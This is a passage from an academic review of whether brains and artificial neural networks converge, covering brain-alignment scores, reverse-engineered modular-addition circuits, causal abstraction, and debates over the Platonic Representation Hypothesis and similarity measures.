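In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in vision. They tested 47 image and video models against 19 visual regions, using brain scans of ten people who had watched about 1,100 three-second video clips. For each region, they chose each model's best layer on 1,000 clips and scored that layer on the other 102. As a reference, they measured how well one person's brain region predicted the same region in another person.

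With linear prediction, the best models matched or beat this reference in almost every region, but the reference was low. In V1, a version of V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, scored 1.10 times the reference while accounting for only about 17 per cent of the variance. Predicting a person's scan from the average of the other nine gives a much higher reference. Very different models scored about equally well, including CLIP, which matches images with captions, and VGGT, which reconstructs scenes in three dimensions. A second measure compares which pairs of clips each system represents as similar. On this measure, the top-ranked model reached 30 to 86 per cent of the brain-to-brain score, depending on the region.

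Höfling and colleagues then added the stricter requirement that a model of V1 reproduce the whole pattern of how well one person's V1 predicts the regions of another person's brain. It predicts the other person's V1 well, V2 somewhat less well, and more distant regions in a characteristic pattern. Suppose V1 in one brain scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 for four regions of another brain, starting with V1. Model A scores 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and model B scores 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. Both models score 0.6 on V1, but A's pattern correlates almost perfectly with the brain's (1.00), while B's correlates negatively (−0.39).

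On the second measure, the patterns from different people's brains had correlations between 0.68 and 0.91, with V1 the most consistent. Every model scored lower. The models with the best individual scores often did badly, and V-JEPA 2 had low pattern scores for most regions. Requiring a model to be close to the best on both measures eliminated most candidates. The brain patterns also had some independent support, since in six of the 19 regions they resembled the physical wiring between regions more than chance would explain.

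Part of the gap may have nothing to do with visual processing. People who watch the same clip tend to move their eyes and shift their attention in similar ways, which could make their brain activity similar in ways that a network without such eye movements or attention could not match. That would still be a real difference between the systems, and it would not explain why models that score equally on one region differ so much on the others.

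These results weaken the no-miracles argument for scores based on linear prediction. If networks with different objectives and architectures all predict a region as well as another brain does, then the prediction isn't difficult enough to support the argument. Höfling and colleagues suggest that brains and networks may share general-purpose features suited to natural scenes but use them differently for particular tasks. The 2014 results came from electrodes in monkeys, so the ceiling found in human scans doesn't apply to them directly. But explaining about half the variance leaves the same ambiguity about what the networks and brains share.

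### Task, architecture or data

Höfling and colleagues' models include some that differ mainly in one respect, which makes a rough comparison possible. These are the shares of variance that linear prediction accounted for in the posterior part of the inferior temporal cortex:

| Architecture | Training images | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a convolutional network | 4 million indoor scenes | Reproduce the image | 0.01 |
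| ResNet-50 | 4 million indoor scenes | Name objects | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 categories | Name objects | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 400 million captioned images | Match image and caption | 0.31 |
| Four vision transformers | 400 million captioned images | Match image and caption | 0.23–0.29 |

Changing the task while keeping the images fixed raised the score from 0.01 to 0.13. Replacing indoor scenes with more varied photographs, with a similar task, raised it further to 0.28. Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer made less difference. The comparison is not a clean experiment, because the versions of ResNet-50 are not identical and the two sets of images have different labels. Still, it agrees with a larger 2024 study by Colin Conwell and colleagues, in which very different architectures scored about equally and the variety of a network's "visual diet"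 was the most consistent influence. For predicting visual cortex, the images seem to matter most, followed by the task and then the choice among modern architectures. For grid cells, the task explains why a module's lattices line up, but only in combination with nonnegative activity and a suitable way of encoding position.

Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 that networks that did a task better also tended to match the brain better. This correlation fitted the contravariance principle, but Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2025 that it no longer held for newer vision models. Höfling and colleagues infer that these models improve by finding solutions unlike the brain's.

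Studies disagree about whether larger and better language models match brains more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans and concluded that they generally do. In one of the studies, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and size, and found that the benefit of size shrank or reversed once they controlled for the larger number of signals in bigger models. In another, Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, matched brains nearly as well as models trained on billions, although the latter were better at predicting words. Of the 25 studies, 22 predicted brain activity from the models' activity, the method on which very different vision models had tied.

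## Reverse-engineering small networks trained on the same task

A network can predict brain activity well without following the same steps as the brain, and nobody can record and alter every neuron in a brain to find out what those steps are. In a small artificial network, researchers can record and alter every unit and connection. They can also train more networks on the same task, with different random starting weights or a different architecture, and check whether the same procedure emerges. This is the most direct test available of whether a shared task produces a shared algorithm, although the tasks are far simpler than anything an animal does.

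### How to show that a network runs an algorithm

Since right answers alone can't identify an algorithm, researchers change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Causal abstraction is a formal version of this test. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task that people and chimpanzees can learn but pigeons apparently can't. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether they show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise.

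Suppose each object is either 0 or 1. The obvious algorithm has two stages. First, a variable $B_1$ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and $B_2$ does the same for the last two. Then the output $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. An XNOR gate checks whether two bits are equal, so this algorithm is a circuit of three XNOR gates.

Geiger and colleagues also built a small network for the task by hand. Its first hidden layer has four ReLU units:

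$$h_1=\rho(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\rho(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\rho(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\rho(x_4-x_3).$$

If the first two inputs are equal, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. The later layers give an output of zero if the two pairs show the same relation and a positive output if they don't. To translate the network into the circuit, read $B_1$ as 1 when $h_1=h_2$, $B_2$ as 1 when $h_3=h_4$, and $C$ as 1 when the output is zero. Here is one intervention in both descriptions:

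| | Circuit | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 1, 1, 0 | $B_1=1$, $B_2=0$, so $C=0$ | Units at 0, 0, 1, 0; positive output |
| Intervention | Set $B_2$ to 1 | Set $h_3$ and $h_4$ to 0 |
| Result | $C=1$ | Output of zero, which means $C=1$ |

The input is still 1, 1, 1, 0, so the network's new answer is wrong, but it matches the circuit's prediction. If every such intervention has matching effects, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network.

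Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When Geiger and others trained one on the same task, they found no group of units that corresponded to $B_1$ or $B_2$. After rotating the axes of a hidden layer, they found that each variable corresponded to a mixture of units.

### Addition on a circle

Most of this research uses modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, the modulus. A clock adds modulo 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Researchers usually choose a prime modulus. They keep some sums out of the training set, so a network can't get those right by memorising.

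Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It soon memorised them, but it got the other sums right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Networks trained without a penalty for large weights or some similar pressure never got past memorising, so the training sums alone did not determine the solution.

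The method that Nanda and colleagues found in the trained network is easier to follow modulo 7. Place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, so that each number $a$ has an angle $wa$, where $w$ is a seventh of a full turn. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle. To add 3 and 5, it combines the stored values using the identities

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb.$$

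The point for 3 is (−0.90, 0.43) and the point for 5 is (−0.22, −0.97). Combining them with the identities gives (0.62, 0.78), which is the point for 1, the correct answer. The network then scores each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is correct.

The neighbouring answers also score fairly well, so the network uses several circles with different *frequencies*. At frequency 2, counting up by one moves two places round the circle instead of one. Adding the scores from the two circles makes the correct answer stand out:

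| Candidate answer | 1 | 0 or 2 | 3 or 6 | 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Total | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |

The network for modulus 113 used five of the 56 possible frequencies. This method's predicted scores accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except those five cut its already tiny error by 70 per cent.

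Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same method with three or four frequencies each. The five networks used 17 different frequencies, and only three appeared in more than one network, which is about as much overlap as we would expect if the frequencies were random. The task gives no reason to prefer one frequency to another. For example, doubling every number modulo 7 turns 3 + 5 = 1 into 6 + 3 = 2, which is also correct. The same doubling turns one frequency into another.

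Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of numbers, so linear regression, used as a similarity measure, can't predict one network's circle or output scores from another's if their frequencies differ. Two networks could therefore follow the same algorithm with perfect accuracy without being even weakly aligned, and Yamins and Nayebi's theorems assume weak alignment.

### The same method for other groups

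Modular addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five cards, where doing one rearrangement after another always gives a rearrangement in the same set. Unlike in addition, the order can change the result. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a method that works for any finite group.

Every finite group has a fixed list of basic ways to write its elements as matrices, such that multiplying the matrices for $a$ and $b$ gives the matrix for their combination. A network can store these matrices, multiply the two it needs and score each candidate $c$ by

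$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where $\rho(a)$ is now the matrix for $a$ and tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The correct answer always gets the highest score, because for that answer the product is the identity matrix. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, the score is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, and the method is the one Nanda and colleagues had found.

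Chughtai and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks without attention on seven groups, with four random starting points each, and concluded that all of them used this method. But the networks differed in which matrices they learned and how many. In 50 runs on the card group, most networks learned two kinds. One was usually a single number, +1 or −1, which records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other was often a particular set of 4 × 4 matrices. A second set of 4 × 4 matrices would have been more efficient, working better for the same total size of weights, but the networks learned it less often.

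Chughtai and colleagues describe this as evidence for weak universality, the claim that networks follow common principles, and against strong universality, the claim that they develop the same features and circuits.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that even the method can differ between networks. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and, in some of them, replaced attention with a plain sum of the two inputs. The ordinary transformers used the method described above, which they call the *clock*. The clock needs to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, and attention can do this because its weights depend on one input while it passes on information from another. The transformers without working attention used a different method, the *pizza*.

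The pizza method takes the average of the two points on the circle. The averages for all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The lines for the different sums cut the circle into slices, and the network finds which slice the average falls in. Modulo 7, the pairs 0 and 1, 3 and 5, and 2 and 6 all add up to 1. Their averages are (0.81, 0.39), (−0.56, −0.27) and (0.20, 0.10), which lie on the same line but on both sides of the centre. The network must therefore treat opposite slices alike, which requires something like an absolute value, and two ReLU units can compute that. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that after attention, a clock circuit has added the angles, while a pizza circuit has added the vectors.

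The two methods give different scores:

$$\text{clock: }\cos w(a+b-c),\qquad \text{pizza: }\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is small when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their average is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. These are the scores for the correct answer:

| Pair | Clock, either circle | Pizza, frequency 1 | Pizza, frequency 2 |
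|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that some work well on the sums where others work poorly. When Zhong and colleagues left theirs with only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right, while the clock network got every sum right. For each circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the pizza network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula.

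Zhong and colleagues then gradually varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp threshold, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks seemed to combine the two methods. The task was the same throughout, so the choice of algorithm depended largely on the architecture.

Many networks used neither. Of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly, only 34 per cent arranged the numbers in circles, and with two to four layers the share fell to between 6 and 12 per cent. Zhong and colleagues' strict definition of a circle may have excluded some slightly distorted ones, but other networks clearly arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Nobody had worked out how those networks solved the task. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a robust regularity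 across studies of modular addition, and cites Zhong and colleagues' study as one of them. That seems too strong, given how many of the networks in that study lacked it.

### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, the second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

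A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, but a unit with a sine-wave response groups numbers in a similar way. It is active for numbers that are close together on its own circle, though they can be far apart in counting order. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each unit narrows the answer to one of these sets, and units with different frequencies together identify the right number.

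They found first-layer units of this kind in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. After they renumbered the circle to allow for frequency, the units looked much alike. In many networks, replacing the units with fitted waves did not change the accuracy. The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies should grow only logarithmically with the modulus. By their formula, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance of a clear margin between right and wrong answers modulo 113, and six are enough modulo 1,009. The counts in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve. Modulo 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact remainders.

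The exception is networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding (the table that turns each number into a list of activations). These learn every possible frequency, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or an embedding changes this. Their central theorem also adds little evidence beyond the discovery of the waves because, as they acknowledge, any unit with a sine-wave response satisfies it, so the approximate cosets follow automatically. The logarithmic count and the preference for exact remainders are better evidence, because the networks could have turned out differently.

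The proposal may extend to other groups. McCracken and colleagues report that Dashiell Stander and others studied networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions as Chughtai and colleagues, and found circuits based on exact cosets instead of matrix multiplication. This finding contradicts Chughtai and colleagues' account but fits the idea that networks sort elements into overlapping classes. McCracken and colleagues suspect that networks do this for all groups, but they have not yet tested the many groups that lie between these two.

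McCracken and colleagues place the solution their networks share at Marr's computational level, but by Marr's definitions it belongs at the algorithmic level. It describes how the networks get the answer, only in less detail than the clock and pizza descriptions do. Whether networks trained on modular addition converge therefore depends on how finely one distinguishes algorithms. Many of them share an algorithm if it is described only as narrowing down the answer with periodic units. If the description also specifies how the two inputs are combined, clocks and pizzas are different algorithms. If it lists the frequencies as well, nearly every network differs from every other.

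These descriptions are useful for different purposes. Marr distinguished his two stereo algorithms by how they fail. By that standard, the clock and the pizza are different algorithms, because only the pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The broad description can't predict this difference, but it can predict roughly how many frequencies a new network will need, whichever method the network uses.

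Algorithms can also appear different because of how researchers analyze them. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to need every frequency, which suggested that they worked differently from networks trained to add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from $3^0$ to $3^5$ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except 0 has an exponent. Multiplying 6 by 4 means adding their exponents, 3 and 4, to get 7, which is 1 modulo 6. The answer is therefore $3^1=3$, which is also the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. When the numbers were arranged by exponent, the networks turned out to use only a few frequencies and to multiply by adding exponents.

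### Several explanations for one network

All these comparisons assume that researchers can tell which algorithm a single network uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two unequal pairs, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

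Méloux and colleagues applied two standard strategies. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when the rest is removed, and then work out what its units do. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for units that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables should. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations contradict one another about which logic gates the network uses or where those gates are.

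Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers increased from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, although the effect levelled off after four gates. This fits the idea behind the contravariance principle, that extra demands rule out possibilities, although the principle is about solutions to a task rather than explanations of one network.

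The result shows that claims of a shared algorithm may be too easy to support, but not that networks trained on the same task use different algorithms. For the larger networks in their study, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 ways to build XOR from simple gates. If each of two unrelated networks passed the intervention test for ten of these at random, there would be an 89 per cent chance that they shared at least one. A researcher who tested only a shared one would conclude that the networks had converged. A stronger claim would require checking which rival algorithms each network fails to match.

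XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves a lot of room for rival explanations. The case for the clock and pizza methods is probably more secure because it rests on thousands of sums and on detailed predictions about the scores, but it can still be disputed, as the disagreement between Chughtai and Stander shows. Méloux and colleagues also split a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

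One response Méloux and colleagues consider is to stop expecting a unique explanation and accept any that lets people predict and control the network. This may be enough for an engineer, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether two systems use the same algorithm. Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't settle which explanation is right either, because several may be about equally simple. The researchers see more promise in a stricter form of causal abstraction, in which an explanation has to account for every part of the network, including the parts outside the circuit it describes.

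Even then, the result depends on how freely researchers may translate between network and algorithm. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the four-input task. One of its two inner variables records whether the first pair matches, and the other holds the final answer. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but one can work that out by checking whether the two variables are equal. If this reconstruction and interventions that rewire the circuit are both allowed, the circuit also implements the original algorithm. Sutter and others proved in 2025 that, under mild conditions, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task if translations are unrestricted. Any two networks that solved the task would then share an algorithm, and convergence would be trivial.

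Geiger and colleagues call all of these implementations, but they don't think all of them are good explanations. A good explanation should predict what the system will do with untried inputs. If a child who has learned to compare shapes and faces really uses the two-stage algorithm, she should also succeed with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A contrived translation that fits only the original inputs gives no reason to expect this. By the same reasoning, two systems that share an algorithm should succeed and fail on the same new cases.

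Two later papers on circuits disagree about how serious the problem is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models, in versions with up to 1.4 billion weights. Changing the input text while keeping the task the same led to different circuits, but these were functionally interchangeable. If that is typical, circuits for the same task differ mostly below the algorithmic level, and two models could share an algorithm even if researchers found different circuits in them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran its own test and found that alternative circuits were not interchangeable.

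## How similar the representations of large models are

Researchers can reverse-engineer a network that only adds numbers modulo 113. Large language and image models have up to trillions of weights and do thousands of things, and nobody can write out the full algorithm of one. But researchers can easily give two of them the same inputs and compare the activity inside, which compares their representations rather than their algorithms. This also tests the contravariance principle, which predicts that large models resemble one another more than small ones do because they have to solve harder and more varied tasks. Whether they do depends heavily on how one measures resemblance.

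### Two similarity measures

Suppose three models each place six inputs on a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Rose | Tulip | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Model B | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Model C | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 |

The *mutual nearest neighbours* score asks only which inputs are close together. For each of the $n$ inputs, list its $k$ closest neighbours in each model, find the share of neighbours that appear on both lists, and average:

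$$\text{score}=\frac{s_1+s_2+\dots+s_n}{n\,k},$$

where $s_i$ is the number of neighbours that the two lists for input $i$ have in common.

With $k=1$, models A and B score 1, because both put the cat next to the dog, the rose next to the tulip and the car next to the truck. Models A and C have the same nearest neighbour only for the cat and the truck, so they score 2/6, or 0.33.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses the whole arrangement. First subtract the average position, which is 5.5 in all three models, and then multiply the results for every pair of inputs. In model A, the cat and the dog give (−5.5) × (−4.5) = 24.75, while the cat and the truck, on opposite sides of the centre, give −30.25. CKA measures how well two models' tables of products match:

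$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

Here $K$ and $L$ are the two tables. Models A and B score 0.26, and models A and C score 0.91. So C is the better match for A by CKA, even though B is the better match by neighbours. Real models represent each input with hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of one, but the two measures can disagree in the same way.

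### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they differ in architecture, training objective and type of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. According to the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a model can recover the structure of that world from either.

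The first comparison covered 78 image models, using ten nearest neighbours and 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 image tasks were more similar to one another than weaker models were. Differences in training images may explain part of this. Sixty of the models were convolutional networks trained on dozens of different datasets, some of them synthetic, and a network that has seen only synthetic patterns is likely to be both weak and unusual.

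Huh and colleagues also compared image models with language models. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to the image models and the matching captions to the language models, then checked whether pictures that were close together in one model had captions that were close together in the other. For each pair of models, they compared all the layers and kept the best score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that matched an image model better also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

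The best scores reached only about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that an input's ten nearest neighbours in one model included on average 1.6 of its ten nearest neighbours in the other. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Some of it probably reflects missing information, because a caption leaves out most of a picture, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Longer captions of the same pictures did produce higher scores.

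### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. First, a model trained on many tasks needs a representation that works for all of them, and few do. Second, larger models can represent more functions, so if there is one best representation, two large models are more likely to get close to it than two small ones. Third, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and they expect this tendency to get stronger as networks grow.

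Only the pressure from many tasks is a constraint at Marr's computational level, because it comes from the problem and the world that produced the data. Huh and colleagues identify it with Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, so it has the same weakness, which is that having fewer possible solutions does not necessarily make them more similar. Capacity is a resource, which Griffiths and colleagues would place between the computational and algorithmic levels. It leads to convergence only if there is a single best representation, which is much of what the hypothesis was supposed to establish. The preference for simplicity belongs to the learning process, like the bias that led Qian and Pehlevan's 40 recurrent networks to the same solution.

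The task alone may well be too weak to make networks' representations match. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) solves a simplified case mathematically, with linear layers inside a larger network. Two such networks can end up with perfectly matching representations, but most of the solutions with the lowest possible error don't match. If these networks converge, something besides the task must lead them to matching solutions.

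Huh and colleagues do give one derivation that starts from the problem. Suppose a model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together or came from unrelated moments. In the best solution, the inner product of their representations is

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability of the two occurring together and $c$ is a constant. If $a$ and $b$ each have a probability of 10 per cent and occur together 5 per cent of the time, they do so five times as often as chance would predict, and the logarithm is 1.6. It makes no difference whether $a$ and $b$ are pictures or sentences. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, and no two events shared either, an image model and a language model trained this way would end up with the same table of inner products.

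Real captions don't meet that condition, but colours provide a partial test. Huh and colleagues built one map of colours from how often they appear near each other in photographs, and others from how language models represent colour words. All of them roughly resembled a standard map of how people perceive colours.

### How size inflates the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models are unrelated. The neighbour score is hardly affected. If two models are unrelated, each of the $k$ neighbours on one model's list has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being on the other's, so the average score is also $k/(n-1)$. This chance level doesn't depend on the models' width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so a score of 0.16 is about 16 times the chance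 level.

For CKA, the chance level grows with $d/n$, the width of the representation divided by the number of inputs. In a very wide space, random points are all about equally far apart. Each model's table of products then has large values where an input is paired with itself and small values everywhere else, so any two such tables look alike. If both models have width $d$ and purely random activity, the expected score is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.43 for a width of 768 and 0.80 for a width of 4,096. The activity of real models varies mostly along fewer directions, which lowers these figures, but wider models still tend to score higher by chance.

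Depth inflates any similarity measure if researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep only the best score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs of layers, and two 32-layer models give 1,024. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best would average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean with 144 pairs and 3.2 with 1,024. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but it still favours deep models.

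The correction is to shuffle the captions, so that they no longer belong to the right pictures, and repeat the whole procedure many times, including the choice of the best pair of layers. Let $\tau$ be the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, a CKA score of 0.60 looks impressive, but if $\tau$ is 0.55, the corrected score is only 0.11.

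Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of models from the families that Huh and colleagues had used. It reduced CKA's correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores showed no systematic increase with size. Other measures that depend on the whole arrangement also lost their trend, while the neighbour score kept its correlation of about 0.85. Models did not agree on distances even between close neighbours, and a comparison of video models with language models gave similar results. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other. Models A and B in the toy example are alike in this way.

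The correction barely affects Huh and colleagues' main measurement from 2024, which was based on neighbours. They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, which they attributed to CKA being too strict. But the correction does weaken the explanation. The derivation from co-occurrence predicts that two models will have the same table of inner products. All their distances would then match too, and CKA would be 1, but the models researchers have measured score far below that.

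### Neighbours, distances and attributes

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because CKA measures the whole arrangement and uses exact distances, while the neighbour score does neither. To separate the two, You and colleagues used a measure of the whole arrangement that does not use exact distances. They found each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted how many links two models share.

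All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally grew with the models' size. You and colleagues then gave less credit for links whose lengths differed. In a strict version, a link lost about 60 per cent of its credit if its lengths differed by 10 per cent. This left only 35 per cent of the original overlap, and 39 per cent for the neighbour score. Stricter requirements always lower the scores, so the drop itself is not very informative, but the trend with size also flattened at both scales. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

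The global half of this conclusion is weaker than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. In the toy example, the trees of models A and B share three of their five links (cat–dog, rose–tulip and car–truck), although the models arrange the three pairs in a different order. Across the 204 pairs of models, the tree score and the neighbour score had a rank correlation of 0.97, as we would expect if they mostly measure the same thing.

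Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, try to explain why neighbours match better across models than distances do. They suppose that each input has a few attributes, and that a model assigns each attribute a direction and represents the input as the sum of its attributes' directions. A dog, for example, might have the attributes "animal", "furry" and "pet". Two models can represent the same attributes but give them different weights. A cat shares all three attributes with a dog, so it will be close to the dog in both models, but the exact distance depends on the weights.

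They trained sparse autoencoders to find such attributes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list, much as Olshausen and Field's model described photographs with a few edges. The resulting features often matched better between image and language models than the original activity did. Language models and text-embedding models also represented common words more similarly than rare ones. This pattern fitted a statistical rule in which the error in representing a word is inversely proportional to the square root of the word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the error.

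Bangachev and colleagues doubt that comparisons with random activity fully explain why wider models have higher CKA scores, since real representations are far from random. A wider model can keep its attribute directions closer to right angles, which reduces interference between them and could make wide models truly more alike. But that kind of similarity should survive the shuffling test, and most of the trend in CKA scores did not.

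### Whether similarity points to one reality

Huh and colleagues link their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successful theories get closer to the truth over time. Landau and Keren (2026) reply in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between models doesn't settle what the models represent. They draw on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. Suppose a pattern of brain activity occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and sometimes when she sees a horse in bad light. We would like to say that the pattern means "dog" and that the horse causes a mistake. But if meaning depended only on correlation, the pattern might just as well mean "dog, or horse in bad light".

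Similarity measures also record only which inputs a model groups together. If two models both group the badly lit horse with the dogs, the shared mistake raises their similarity score. Landau and Keren think that to show what a model's activity represents, researchers have to find out how the rest of the model uses it and how it contributes to success or failure at a task. Until they do, the evidence supports only the claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Huh and colleagues' more modest claim that models converge on shared statistics. The modest claim is enough for Marr's argument, which requires only that the systems share a problem and a solution.

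### Matching individual neurons

None of the measures above requires single units to match. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems suggest looking for matching units in a transformer among what researchers usually call neurons, the hidden units of the part that handles each position separately. In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues asked whether networks with different random starting weights learn the same representations, which they called convergent learning. Huh and colleagues also describe "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of image models and were found by Amil Dravid and others in 2023.

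Such units seem to be rare in language models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared models that differed only in their random seeds and found that just 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same text, even though the models shared their architecture, data and training objective. The units in Thobani and colleagues' image networks also did not fully match one to one.

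One possible reason is that neurons are the wrong units to compare. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron to represent several unrelated concepts. If concepts are assigned to neurons arbitrarily, two networks could learn the same concepts and still have no matching neurons. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are supposed to separate the concepts.

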